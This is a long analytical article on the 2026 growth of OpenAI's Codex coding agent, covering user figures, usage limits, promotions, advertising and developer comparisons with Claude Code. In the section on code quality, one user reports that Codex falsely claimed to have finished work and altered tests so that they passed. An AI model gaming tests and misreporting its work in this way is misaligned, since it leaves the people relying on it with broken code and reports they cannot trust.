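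The two articles almost certainly draw on the same figures from OpenAI, since both pair a tripling with a fivefold rise. Altman's post gives the start of the year as the starting date, so the simplest conclusion is that Fortune reported the right multiple with the wrong starting date. Fortune also updated its article on 5 March to include the latest user figure, so OpenAI may have calculated the tripling from an earlier, lower total. In that case the New Year level was below 0.53 million, perhaps nearer 0.4 million.

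On the better dating of the tripling in weekly users, Codex had already grown by more than half in January, before the new model or the app existed. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said overall usage had doubled between mid-December and 2 February, which supports this dating. That leaves roughly another doubling in the month after the launch, which free access, the new model and advertising all helped to produce. If weekly users had instead tripled after 5 February, the model and the app would have had a much larger effect.

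If users tripled while tokens grew fivefold, the average Codex user consumed about two-thirds more tokens than at New Year. The amount of finished work may not have grown as much, because a long task uses more tokens with each round. A minority of users running several agents all day could also have raised the average alone.

OpenAI told Fast Company that more than half a million people were using Codex through ChatGPT's two cheapest plans, Free and Go. It believed that many of them did not write code, reasoning that heavy users tend to pay for higher limits. This is plausible, but the evidence is fairly weak, because a student programmer or a professional briefly trying Codex as an alternative to Claude Code would also have been on a cheap plan.

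### Windows and the next four million

The app reached Windows on 4 March through the Microsoft Store (Vaughan 2026, *Codex CLI at One Year*). Kahn's figure of 1.6 million dates from that day or the next, so it includes almost no users of the Windows app, although people with Windows computers could already use Codex in other ways.

The total rose quickly afterwards. On 8 April Sottiaux announced 3 million weekly users, up from 2 million "a little under a month ago" (Business Today's *OpenAI Codex celebrates 3 million weekly users* (2026) quotes the post). Codex therefore reached 2 million around 10 March, within about a week of the Windows release. That release may have contributed to the growth, but OpenAI did not publish separate figures for Windows, and there were other possible causes. For instance, Cisco, Nvidia and several other companies had rolled Codex out to their programmers by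 early March, according to Kahn.

Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reported in April that Codex had grown from 3 million to 4 million users in two weeks. Codex then took about six weeks to pass 5 million, so a projection from April's growth rate would have greatly overestimated the number of users by June.

By then the milestones had become promotional events. Altman reset everyone's usage limits when Codex reached three million users, and he promised to do the same at each further million up to ten. Users who had exhausted their weekly allowance early therefore stood to benefit when the count reached the next million.

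All these totals cover every form of Codex, and OpenAI did not break them down by cloud service, terminal program, editor extension and app. In April, Business Today described Codex as a cloud-based agent, which was true of one version. A reader could have concluded that 3 million people were sending their code to OpenAI's servers, though most of them may not have been.

### Office workers and OpenAI's own staff

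In June, OpenAI said that "knowledge workers" made up about 20% of the 5 million people using Codex, or about a million people, and that their numbers were growing more than three times as fast as those of developers. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), lists analysts, marketers, designers, researchers and bankers among them. They mainly used Codex to produce reports, spreadsheets, presentations and contracts.

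When a smaller group grows faster, its growth rate can lead readers to overestimate or underestimate its share of new users. If the 4 million developers grew by 10% in some period and the million knowledge workers by 30%, Codex would gain 400,000 developers and 300,000 knowledge workers. Developers would still make up most of the new users, but their share would be about 57%, compared with 80% of existing users.

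OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress this group. It gave the report first to Axios, which described a bet that agents could help office workers make sense of the documents and messages that earlier software had encouraged them to produce. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) stated that the report's purpose was "to reclaim some buzz" from Anthropic's Claude products, notably Cowork. It still accepted the main finding because it matched what Constellation had been hearing from customers and others.

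OpenAI also published figures for its own staff. LatestLY reported in February that 95% of OpenAI's engineers used Codex every week and that the volume of pull requests had risen by 70%. By late June, nearly 98% of all employees used it, up from roughly 40%, according to *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026). These people work for the company that makes Codex, and many of them help to build it, so it is unsurprising that most of them use it. The rise from 40% is more informative than the 98%, because OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters already worked for the company when fewer than half of its staff used Codex. Codex must have become more useful to them, or not using it must have become more awkward.

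The increase in pull requests is harder to interpret because a team can open more of them by splitting its work into smaller pieces or by letting agents propose changes nobody would have bothered to make by hand.

Constantin's article reports a 137-fold increase in use by people who are not developers. An increase that large is possible only from a very small base. If the figure had counted people, and if they were the same group as the million knowledge workers of early June, the starting point would have been about 7,300 users, a small fraction of Codex's users even at New Year. Without the starting point, the multiple doesn't show whether use became widespread or remained niche.

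Constantin's main objection is that every figure came from OpenAI, which sells Codex and was measuring its own success. The greater risk is that OpenAI could choose which numbers to publish, rather than that it invented them. Between February and June it released figures for monthly developers, downloads, percentage growth, weekly users, tokens and the share of its staff using Codex, each of which was rising at the time. An outsider cannot tell whether the unpublished measures were rising too. OpenAI did not release the number of people who downloaded the app in February and were still using it in April, which would be especially useful.

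### The merger into ChatGPT

On 9 July OpenAI merged the Codex app into the ChatGPT desktop program. On the same day it released a new model, GPT-5.6, and launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for research, files and other office tasks. The combined program offered Chat, Work and Codex side by side. The Codex app had been a separate product for a little over five months.

Some programmers disliked Codex becoming ChatGPT's desktop program. Theo Browne, who created a popular set of tools for building websites, called it a terrible idea. *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网), reports his complaint and adds that users had trouble seeing why Codex and Work were separate, since both could read files, call tools and carry out long tasks, and both drew on the same allowance. Sottiaux replied that the team would keep improving the program and that a single interface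 was worth trying.

From then on OpenAI announced one total for both products:

| Date (2026) | Active users | What the total covered |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | 1.6 million | All forms of Codex |
| 8 April | 3 million | All forms of Codex |
| Late April | 4 million | All forms of Codex |
| 2 June | 5 million | All forms of Codex |
| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
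| 21 July | About 10 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work |
| 21 August | About 20 million | Coding and work agents together |

The later rows of the table describe a different population from the earlier ones, so their totals are not directly comparable. The count took more than five months to reach 6 million users, then rose by another 14 million in less than six weeks. 董 puts ChatGPT's audience at 900 million people a week, and the August total is little more than 2% of that. If one in a hundred ChatGPT users tried Work, the total would rise by 9 million even if no new programmers opened Codex.

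The ifeng article also pointed out that, as the reported total rose from 6 to 9 million, OpenAI did not explain whether "active" meant daily, weekly or over some other period, though other reports treated the totals as weekly. The article added that OpenAI did not distinguish between people who had moved over from the old Codex app and ChatGPT users who had triggered one of the new functions for the first time. OpenAI also did not say what a person had to do to count as active. A user of the February app could schedule an automation to run every morning while they were away, and OpenAI published nothing that settles whether that person counted.

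There is still evidence that usage grew over the summer. According to 董, traffic in the first 48 hours after the launch was about twice the previous peak, and Sottiaux described how his team had got roughly 10% more capacity per subscriber from its servers. Altman wrote that use of the company's agents had grown 2.5 times in a week and warned of possible disruptions to the service. A loose definition of "active" could inflate the user count but would not strain the servers. However, the totals do not support attributing the growth to Codex, let alone to the former app.

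Sottiaux announced on 21 August that Codex had passed 20 million active users. CNBC had meanwhile obtained internal OpenAI data with about the same number, but 虎嗅网 points out that this number covered the company's coding and work agents together. The match makes the number somewhat more credible, since OpenAI had not prepared the internal data for publication. But it also means that by August "Codex" could evidently refer to both agents, even when the head of the Codex team used the word.

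The Huxiu article proposes comparing the 20 million with the combined users of Claude Code and Cowork, and perhaps also those of Claude Tag, an agent Anthropic introduced in June for teams outside programming. This is fairer than a comparison with Claude Code alone, but it still favors OpenAI, because ChatGPT's huge audience can reach Work with one click from the chatbot.

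## Free access, a new model and advertising

Codex gained about half a million weekly users in the app's first week, as estimated from OpenAI's later figures. That week OpenAI also let people try Codex for free, doubled usage limits for paying users, replaced its main coding model and bought a one-minute Super Bowl ad. All of these probably helped, but outsiders can roughly measure only the effect of free access from the published numbers.

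### The launch offer

Until February, Codex was available only on ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, and more expensive plans. When the app came out, OpenAI opened Codex "for a limited time" to the Free plan and the $8 Go plan, and doubled the usage limits on all the other plans. According to Willison, Altman said the offer would last two months. It applied to every form of Codex, so programmers could use the higher limits in a terminal without installing the app.

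A week later, Altman wrote that Free and Go users would keep their access after the promotion, though "we may have to reduce limits there". eWeek attributed part of the million downloads to the offer.

In late February, OpenAI counted half a million Codex users on its Free and Go plans, neither of which had included Codex in January. Codex's weekly total grew by nearly 0.8 million between the launch and early March. If the half million is also a weekly count, these users account for about two-thirds of that growth. Some of them would have paid for Plus if they had needed to, and a few may have moved down from it. Even so, Codex would very probably have grown much more slowly without free access.

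### How a usage limit runs out

The number of Codex tasks a ChatGPT subscription covers varies. A spring 2026 version of OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* gives Plus subscribers 30 to 150 messages to GPT-5.3-Codex in a five-hour window and states that a weekly limit may also apply. The range is wide because a small script takes far less computing than a long task in a large repository. Tasks run on the user's own machine and in the cloud count toward the same allowance.

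Subscribers who use up their allowance can wait or buy credits. *Beyond rate limits* (Cohen, 2026) describes how OpenAI's servers switch a user from the allowance to credits. For each request, they check the remaining allowance and, if it is empty, the user's credit balance, so that the agent can keep working. They deduct the credits a moment later, and OpenAI refunds the difference if the delay lets a user overspend.

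Agents use up an allowance much faster than chat does. A person might send a chatbot dozens or perhaps hundreds of prompts a day, whereas a coding agent can make thousands of requests, as Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) points out. The requests also get longer, because the harness resends the whole conversation at every round. Suppose a task begins with a prompt of 10,000 tokens and each round adds 1,000. After 20 rounds the model has taken in 390,000 tokens, and after 40 rounds about 1.2 million, so a task with twice as many rounds costs three times as much. (The discount for text the servers have just processed makes the real difference in cost smaller.)

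Running four such tasks at once quadruples the total. The app made this easy, so the doubled limits were more useful to people who ran several agents in it, as OpenAI intended, than to people who ran a single agent in a terminal.

### Codex and Claude Code, plan by plan

In February, OpenAI and Anthropic charged the same for two of their plans and differed on the rest. Confusingly, "Pro" was the name of both Anthropic's $20 plan and OpenAI's $200 plan.

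| Monthly price | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | Free, under the launch offer | Not included |
| $8 | Go, under the launch offer | No such plan |
| $20 | Plus | Pro |
| $100 | No such plan until April | Max, lower tier |
| $200 | Pro | Max, higher tier |

Two days after the launch, during a dispute over Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, Altman said that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people" (Ars Technica, *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads*, 2026). The list prices support his claim only at $0 and $8, where Codex was available and Claude Code was not. For anyone paying $20 or $200, the two companies' price lists did not allow a direct comparison of how much work the money bought.

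Mowshowitz's February post on the new model included several users' comments on Codex's usage limits. Jan Slominski said the $20 Plus plan's allowance was comparable to that of Claude's $100 plan. Petr Baudis said he could not use up his subscription unless he ran agents in parallel, and called it "insane value". Christopher Ehrlich, who was on the $200 plan, spent four days having Codex translate the 1989 game SimCity into another programming language and never reached a limit.

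All these reports date from the weeks when limits were doubled. If Slominski was right, Plus without the doubling would have offered about half the usage of Claude's $100 plan for a fifth of the price, which is still a bargain, though this rests on one person's impression. The new model's low token use probably helped too. David Manheim rated it below Opus 4.6, Anthropic's newest model, but found that it used a fraction of the tokens.

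Another user Mowshowitz quoted suspected that Claude might keep its lead in revenue even if Codex overtook it in usage, because Opus's "meager" limits pushed people onto the $200 plan. One could reply that heavy Claude users paid more because they thought the results were worth it. The closest reaction to this argument in the post is a joke by a user called JB, who told people to use Opus and "go into debt if you have to".

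Throughout February, customers who disliked Claude's limits could switch to Codex for $20 or for free, but Anthropic's run-rate revenue still rose by $6 billion that month, to $19 billion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the figure at a conference, and Kahn reported it. The total covers all of Anthropic's products, including sales to large companies that never considered a $20 plan, so it is only indirect evidence about individual programmers. But it suggests that cheaper Codex plans were not causing customers to leave in large numbers.

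### The model that came three days later

OpenAI said GPT-5.3-Codex was 25% faster than its predecessor, and Altman added that it needed less than half the tokens for the same tasks. If both figures held for a typical job, generating text would take at most about 40% as long as before, though running the project's tests would take the same amount of time.

The new model's speed changed how Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, worked. In Every's *Transcript* of an interview recorded just after the Super Bowl, he said he had been starting four tasks of 10 or 15 minutes each and coming back to them later. With the new model he could do less of that and "stay more in the flow". The faster model made Codex more attractive, but it also slightly weakened the case for an app that manages many agents at once.

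Paying ChatGPT customers got the model first, so its reputation could have attracted people on the Free plan that week, but they could not yet use it. There is better evidence that the model mattered to paying users. For example, the Hacker News commenter jtrn condemned the app in its first days and praised it after the model changed.

Andrew Ambrosino, who leads development of the desktop app, attributes its success almost entirely to the models. According to Lenny Rachitsky's summary of their June podcast interview, Ambrosino was confident that the same app would have failed if OpenAI had released it in November 2025. He similarly criticized the May 2025 cloud service, which was meant to complete tasks on its own at a time when models could not do so reliably. Claude Code asked questions and worked alongside the user, which better suited the models of the time.

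Nobody can test what would have happened in November, but one fact favors Ambrosino. Overall use of Codex doubled between mid-December, when GPT-5.2-Codex came out, and 2 February, without any desktop app. A better model was evidently enough to bring growth, or at least to coincide with it, since interest in coding agents was rising generally over the holidays. The improvement that mattered for his argument must also have come largely from that December model, because more than 200,000 people downloaded the app on its first day, before GPT-5.3-Codex existed for the public. (He may of course have meant that the November app would have been downloaded and then abandoned.)

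His comparison leaves out the fact that a November release would have had no Super Bowl advertisement and perhaps no free access. It also leaves out changes to the app itself. In the interview with Every, Ambrosino said the team had started building the app before it started on skills, and that combining the two made the app feel rich and interactive.

### A Super Bowl advertisement for Codex

ChatGPT is OpenAI's best-known product, but the company used its 60-second commercial on 8 February to promote Codex. Dan Shipper, who interviewed Sottiaux for Every, said he would have expected a commercial for ChatGPT. Sottiaux called the choice "quite surprising" too. He explained that the app was more inviting to people who were "a little bit less technical", and that the team hoped to inspire more of them to build something.

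OpenAI's marketing chief, Kate Rouch, gave a broader reason for the ad in Marketing Brew's *OpenAI’s CMO on the brand’s Super Bowl spot, the AI Bowl* (2026). She wanted viewers to feel that they could take part in the changes AI was bringing and that such tools were not meant for "somebody smarter than you". *OpenAI, Google, Amazon, and Meta Made AI the Star of Super Bowl* (Jungco, 2026) reported that 30 seconds of airtime cost about $8 million on average, which implies roughly $16 million for a spot of this length. The University of Oxford's *MondAI Roundup* (2026) estimated the cost at $10 million to $20 million.

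The app was an odd fit for that audience. It ran only on recent Macs, so most viewers who wanted to build things would have had to use Codex another way. Sottiaux also told Shipper that people "should probably be able to read code" to get the most out of Codex, and that a version for everyone else would come to ChatGPT at some point. OpenAI released ChatGPT Work five months later.

Sottiaux described a "giant surge of traffic" that strained the servers soon after the spot aired at about 4 p.m. Pacific time, and he was amazed that people were installing the app during the game. He gave no numbers and said OpenAI was still measuring the effect.

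The outside data are about chatbots. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* reports figures from the bank BNP Paribas showing that Claude's daily users rose by 11% after the Super Bowl and ChatGPT's by 2.7%. ChatGPT started from a far larger base, and the figures leave out Codex, so they do not show whether OpenAI chose the right product to advertise.

The advertisement can have contributed only a little to the first million downloads, because Altman announced that number the day after it aired. The app had already passed half a million within days of its release. Any large effect from the advertisement would appear in downloads over the rest of February.

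### Why the first week cannot separate the causes

Only the first-day figure of 200,000 downloads predates the new model and the advertisement. But the free offer and the press coverage began on the same day as the app, so even that figure has at least three possible causes.

More precise dates would not fully show how much each cause contributed, because the causes depended on each other. A student might ignore the launch, see the advertisement on Sunday, discover that Codex is free, and download the app because the terminal looks intimidating. If any one of the advertisement, the free plan or the app had been missing, OpenAI would not have gained this user, so dividing the credit among them would be misleading.

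OpenAI could still use its unpublished records to estimate the effects of the advertisement and the new model. The Super Bowl audience is mostly American, so a jump in American downloads on the evening of 8 February without a similar jump elsewhere would give a fair idea of the advertisement's effect. Comparing Free users with Plus users before and after 5 February would help estimate the effect of the new model.

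### The Pentagon contract

On February 28, OpenAI gave people a reason to leave when it announced an agreement to supply its models for the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic over a similar contract had just collapsed because Anthropic insisted on limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on autonomous weapons. Hours before OpenAI's announcement, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk".

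Altman said OpenAI's contract contained language meant to impose the same limits, but legal experts doubted the language would work. He later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI renegotiated parts of it. Meanwhile, critics called for a boycott of ChatGPT, and an online campaign urging people to switch helped make Claude the most popular free app in Apple's App Store.

Kahn, who reported all this in the same article as Codex's 1.6 million users, found it unclear whether OpenAI was losing any developers over the revolt. The App Store ranking reflects chatbot downloads by the general public, a different market. The boycott did no obvious damage to Codex's later totals, which reached about 2 million weekly users by around 10 March. But the Windows app came out on 4 March, in the middle of the boycott, and some developers may well have left while a larger number of newcomers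 joined.

### When the limits came down

The doubled limits ended on 2 April. On the same day, OpenAI began charging credits by the tokens a task consumed instead of by average estimates per message. A week later it introduced a $100 plan with five times the Codex allowance of Plus. It also "rebalanced" Plus to favor more sessions across the week over long ones on a single day, which VentureBeat's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro $100 tier with 5X usage limits for Codex* took to mean less use per day.

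In response, users complained angrily in a *Codex Rate Limits Discussion Thread* on OpenAI's forum. One subscriber, who was building an email-filing tool for a law firm in the evenings, used up a whole five-hour allowance and 12% of the weekly one with three small prompts. At that rate, the week's allowance would cover about 25 prompts. Others thought they could do only an eighth or a tenth as much as before, and some announced that they were leaving for Claude. Another user told them to be grateful for two months of free computing, since OpenAI had said when it would end.

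The end of the doubled allowance should only have halved what people could do, so it cannot explain a tenfold drop. The new way of counting tokens probably hit people with large projects hard. OpenAI also seems to have moved part of the allowance from the five-hour window to the week. In another thread, *Weekly limit ran out even though I never hit the 5-hour limit*, a customer quoted an email announcing a price cut for business accounts and more total Codex use per week. Consistent with this, one of the angriest posters thought the weekly limit was fair and complained only about the five-hour one. The law firm's developer had already begun to reach the weekly limit in mid-March, while the offer was still running.

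People who post in a thread about limits are hardly a typical sample, and Codex kept growing. Altman (2026) announced four million users less than two weeks after three million, whereas growing from two to three million had taken about four weeks. The doubled limits were therefore not necessary for growth, at least by then, although the most expensive plan kept the benefit of the doubling permanently. The spring figures do not show whether free access was necessary, because OpenAI never withdrew it. The Free and Go plans were still on its price list in May.

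### Resets and referrals

The resets that Altman granted at each million users softened the change. A reset gave almost a full week of extra usage to someone who had used 90% of their weekly allowance, but almost nothing to someone whose week had just begun.

Later OpenAI let users save a reset for when they needed it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kicks off the AI price wars with flexible rate-limit resets* reports that Plus and Pro subscribers could also invite up to three friends, and that the subscriber and the friend each earned another reset once the friend sent a first message to Codex. That message might well be enough to count the friend as a weekly active user. Although such users are real, this kind of promotion makes the user count a less reliable sign of the product's quality.

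Anthropic, which was short of computing capacity, restricted access instead. In May it began requiring a separate monthly credit to use Claude subscriptions with outside agent programs, and angry customers replied that they were switching to Codex. Axios reported in the same article that Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex. OpenAI was repeating its February tactic, so it presumably did not consider the first attempt a failure.

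### The jump after GPT-5.6

In July, as in February, a new model arrived together with a new way to reach it and more generous terms, so the model's own effect is hard to isolate. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and the announced total rose from 6 million to 8 million within days. At the same time, the app moved into ChatGPT and the count began to include ChatGPT Work. 董 reports that OpenAI also temporarily removed the five-hour limit for Plus, Pro and Business subscribers and reset everyone's allowance.

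董 also reports that Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% within hours of OpenAI passing 7 million users, which suggests a reaction. However, Anthropic's *Claude Code May–July 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) dates the increase to 13 May, so Anthropic only extended it in July. OpenAI's own looser limits lasted a little longer. According to Morph's *Codex pricing*, the five-hour limit returned to the Plus plan on 25 August, four days after Sottiaux announced 20 million users.

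## How developers compared Codex with Claude Code

Most people who compared Codex with Claude Code in February were comparing GPT-5.3-Codex with Claude Opus 4.6, both released on the 5th. Mowshowitz gathered dozens of their opinions in a post about a week later. He already thought highly of Claude Code. In *Claude Codes*, written before either model came out, he called Claude Code with Opus 4.5 "for now, special" and noted that almost none of the excitement about coding agents was about Codex.

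### Mowshowitz's February verdict

Mowshowitz now judged Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex to be competitive with Claude Code and Opus 4.6 for programming. For most other work, he thought Opus 4.6 was clearly the best model, except on problems hard enough to need Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. He advised anyone serious about coding agents to try both and see which one or which combination suited them. He thought sticking with the one they liked better would not be a big mistake, especially if they had already put work into customizing it.

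He could judge most non-coding work from his own use of Claude. Claude also benefited because OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex only in Codex, not in ChatGPT, which made it an unlikely choice for everyday questions. He relied on other people for the programming comparison because he was "not a sufficiently ambitious or skilled coder" to compare the two on demanding professional jobs. He wrote in *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5* that his prompts almost never kept an agent running for more than ten minutes.

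Mowshowitz collects posts from social media, sorts them into favorable and unfavorable, quotes them at length and forms an overall impression. "Those reports robustly disagree," he wrote, and he concluded that the right answer would differ from user to user. A reader suggested in the comments that the two products might instead be about equally good, with bad experiences due to luck, though the reader also suspected that some people really do suit one model better. Readers can't tell from these reports which explanation is right, because hardly anyone gave both agents the same job several times. Someone who tries each agent once will easily mistake a chance failure for a lasting weakness. Mowshowitz's advice holds up either way, since a trial is worthwhile unless the products are equal, in which case the choice matters little.

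### Altman's posts about engineers switching

Mowshowitz was much less comfortable with how OpenAI's executives promoted Codex. X user Craig Weiss had written that "nearly all of the best engineers i know are switching from claude to codex". Altman reposted this, adding that he had always thought Codex would eventually win but was "pleasantly surprised to see it happening so quickly". Brockman, reposting someone else, called Codex "an excellent & uniquely powerful daily driver".

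Mowshowitz objected to what he called "inception", an attempt to plant the idea that Codex had already won. He did not mind a company praising its product, ignoring its competitor or keeping quiet about its weaknesses. By his reading, Codex clearly had a minority of the market, and most people thought it was competitive but not the best. He also wrote that the replies to Weiss did not support Weiss's story.

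The objection applies more to Altman's post than to Brockman's, which is ordinary praise. The replies are also weak evidence, because people who disagree with a post have more reason to answer it. Weiss may have described his acquaintances accurately, but he gave no numbers, and Altman, a chief executive with a huge audience, presented Weiss's remark as evidence of a trend.

In its launch announcement, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex "the most capable agentic coding model to date" and wrote that Codex could now do "nearly anything developers and professionals can do on a computer". Altman said the model felt like "more of a step forward than the benchmarks suggest". As evidence, the company said its own staff had used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its release. It also reported that people in an early test were happier with Codex than with OpenAI's earlier models because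 it understood their intentions better and got more done each turn. GPT-5.3-Codex itself had devised the measures behind this finding, at a researcher's request, and applied them to the session records. The finding does not show how Codex compares with Claude Code.

Some excellent engineers switched to Codex. OpenAI's developer website displays posts by Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty. After going back and forth between Opus and Codex 5.3, Hashimoto went a week without using Opus and called Codex 5.3 the "first model to get me off of Opus... ever". In another post, he described a bug that he and others had been trying to fix for more than six months. Codex solved it from a vague prompt in 45 minutes for $4.14, after Opus 4.6 and Codex's other reasoning settings had failed. OpenAI chose which posts to display, so the page doesn't show how many people tried Codex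 and went back.

Later reporting gives Altman's claim some support. In *The Unintended Consequences of Codex's Comeback*, Palazzolo wrote for The Information that many developers were moving to Codex because OpenAI had improved it for longer and more complex tasks, though she still called Claude Code more popular. Altman may have been right that developers were shifting toward Codex while exaggerating how far the shift had gone in February.

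### The benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. OpenAI published its scores in the launch announcement, and Anthropic published its own in the system card, a long technical report released with each new model.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-5.3-Codex | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete 89 realistic jobs by typing commands in a terminal | 77.3% | 65.4% |
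| OSWorld-Verified | Edit documents, browse the web and manage files on a desktop computer | 64.7% | 72.7% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Solve software engineering problems in four programming languages | 56.8% | No score in the system card |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solve 500 problems in one language, Python | No score in the announcement | 80.8% |

Mowshowitz called Terminal-Bench a clear win for Codex. Anthropic had announced the highest score on that test, and GPT-5.3-Codex beat it the same day by almost 12 points, or about 11 of the 89 tasks.

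Part of that lead probably comes from the harness. Anthropic tested Opus in a harness called Terminus-2, not in Claude Code. It also tested OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, which scored 57.5% in Terminus-2 but 64.7% in OpenAI's own terminal program. OpenAI published a score of 64.0% for that model, so it very likely ran its tests in its own harness. If that harness added the same seven points to GPT-5.3-Codex's score, the new model's lead over Opus was closer to five points than twelve. Developers who buy Codex also get the harness, so they still benefit from those seven points, but comparing the two products would require a score for Opus in Claude Code, which Anthropic did not report.

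Both companies also set their models to think for as long as possible. At its lowest effort setting, Opus produced 40% fewer tokens and its score dropped ten points to 55.1%, a difference almost as large as the gap between the two companies' models.

OSWorld tests how well a model operates a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. People score about 72%, so Opus was level with them, while GPT-5.3-Codex remained behind despite a large improvement on its predecessor's 38.2%. The results are weak evidence of how well either model fixes bugs in a repository, but they support Mowshowitz's preference for Claude in other kinds of work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks such as presentations and spreadsheets, also supports it. GPT-5.3-Codex only matched the general model GPT-5.2 on that test, and in a version run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, graders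 who did not know which model had produced which answer would have preferred Opus 4.6 to GPT-5.2 about 70% of the time.

Codex's much lower score in the last two rows of the table is not directly comparable with Opus's, because OpenAI reported results on SWE-Bench Pro and Anthropic on SWE-Bench Verified, which is easier. GPT-5.2 scored 55.6% on Pro and 80.0% on Verified, so changing the test alone can produce a gap of 24 points. Mowshowitz noted that Pro scores also depend on who measures them, and he could not tell whether Codex was ahead of Opus. Codex barely improved on its predecessor's 56.4% on Pro, though it used fewer tokens.

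Some experienced users had stopped paying attention to benchmark scores. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who used both agents heavily in the days after the release, wrote in Interconnects' *Opus 4.6, Codex 5.3, and the post-benchmark era* (2026) that he had barely looked at the scores and that nothing in them would have convinced him that either model was much better. He judged the agents by how they handled his own work.

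### Correct code, speed and review

The most common praise for Codex was that its code worked. Calvin French-Owen makes this case in the most detail in *Coding Agents in Feb 2026* (2026). He had helped launch the web version of Codex and had since worked extensively with Claude Code. He had long thought the difference between the models was negligible, but changed his mind after seeing automated reviews of many pull requests. Claude Opus would build web page components that passed their tests but not add them to the page. It also made off-by-one errors and left subtle bugs that depended on the order of events.

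Reviews from Codex and from Bugbot, a tool made by Cursor, persuaded French-Owen. An OpenAI model might be better at spotting the typical mistakes of Anthropic's models than its own, so the separate review from Bugbot matters. French-Owen warned that his projects were new and much smaller than the commercial ones he had worked on.

Several users told Mowshowitz that Codex had solved problems after Claude got stuck. Thomas Ahle said Claude had been stuck for hours "in a hole of its own making" until Codex fixed the problem in ten minutes. Jordan Bryan had hit several dead ends with Opus before Codex succeeded on the first attempt. Such comparisons favor whichever agent is used second, because it starts with a clean conversation and the user has by then learned more about the problem. In March, however, another user reported that when Claude got stuck, OpenAI's next model would break the code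 in a new way that Claude could then fix.

*GPT-5.3 Codex* (Shipper and Parrott, 2026) describes a somewhat fairer trial at Every, in which Naveen Naidu gave both agents the same large redesign. Codex finished without build errors, so the program could be assembled and run, whereas Claude had a few build failures and never finished. This was one task, and Naidu had already been using the new OpenAI model for two weeks. His colleague Andrey Galko called the release "a solid upgrade, not a revelation" and noticed no standout difference from earlier Codex models.

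Others doubted the quality of Codex's code. Petr Baudis was not sure that Codex was the better engineer, because its laziness led to bad shortcuts, and a user called lennx found that it made things too complicated too early. Christopher Ehrlich, who used it to translate SimCity, complained that it still lied about having finished and changed tests to make them pass, "like all other models". He therefore ran the original code and the translation on the same arbitrary inputs, and kept the agent working until their results always matched.

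In *When Coding Tools Compete* (2026), Pawel Jozefiak describes running both agents for two weeks on the code of his own automated assistant. When he asked for better error handling in one function, Claude Code fixed that function. Codex fixed it and also changed the four other scripts that called it, made the error messages consistent and pointed out an outdated library. Jozefiak was delighted, but a programmer who has to review every changed line might have found this excessive and preferred Claude Code's smaller diff.

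On speed the reports contradict each other outright:

| User | Speed of Codex |
|---|---|
| Jozefiak | Noticeably faster than Claude Code |
| Klaassen | Surprisingly fast |
| French-Owen | Slow |
| Shumer | Slower than Opus 4.5, with some runs of more than eight hours |

The settings explain some of this. French-Owen and the developer Matt Shumer both ran Codex at its highest reasoning levels, which take longest. French-Owen mainly blamed how Codex organized its work. Claude Code ran several helper agents, or subagents, at once and used a small, fast model to read through the files, whereas Codex mostly did everything in one conversation. Jozefiak counted the time until the job was done and found that Codex needed fewer attempts. He also mistakenly credited a custom chip; OpenAI used special chips only for Codex-Spark.

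Codex had a good reputation for reviewing code as well as writing it. Klaassen kept Claude as his main tool but started using Codex for reviews, research and long builds. French-Owen had stopped using Claude's reviews because they did not seem to catch real problems. In March, Anthropic released a review service in which a team of agents searches for bugs and checks each one before reporting it. Each review cost $15 to $25 on average. An advocate of Codex said its reviews usually cost $1 or less. In *Claude Code, Cowork and Codex #6*, Mowshowitz admitted that he did not know whether the cheaper reviews were as good.

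### Plans, vague requests and design

Claude's supporters mostly praised its help before any code was written. French-Owen used Claude Code to write plans, explain how a piece of software worked and operate his terminal. He always left something out when he planned a feature, and Opus was good at pointing it out.

Lambert complained that Codex needed a more detailed description of a task than Claude did, and might skip files or put things in strange places. If he asked Claude to clean up a branch and open a pull request, he could trust it to work out what he meant. He accepted that Codex was slightly better at finding and fixing bugs, but he would recommend Claude to anyone with little experience of software. Every's reviewers similarly wrote that the new Codex model "still does what you say, not what you mean".

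Two users Mowshowitz quoted gave opposite accounts of which model would push back on them. One, who posts as deepfates, gave Codex and Opus the same problem and opening messages. He found Codex "too eager to agree" and start building, while Opus objected at the right moments. The other, Tobias Lins, had found that Codex was the first model to push back on his plans, while Opus built whatever he asked for. Mowshowitz said he had been most excited to hear Lins's report, but he could not tell which user's experience was more typical.

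The strongest dissent on vague requests comes from Shumer's *My GPT-5.3-Codex Review* (2026). When his prompts left out important details, Codex made assumptions "shockingly similar" to the decisions he would have made, and he considered this judgment the model's most important improvement. His account warrants caution because he was comparing Codex with Opus 4.5 (he published on the day Opus 4.6 came out) and because he says he usually writes extremely detailed prompts with tests that define success, which leave fewer gaps for the model to fill. The user eternalist had the opposite experience and went back to GPT-5.2 for any task that was likely to be ambiguous.

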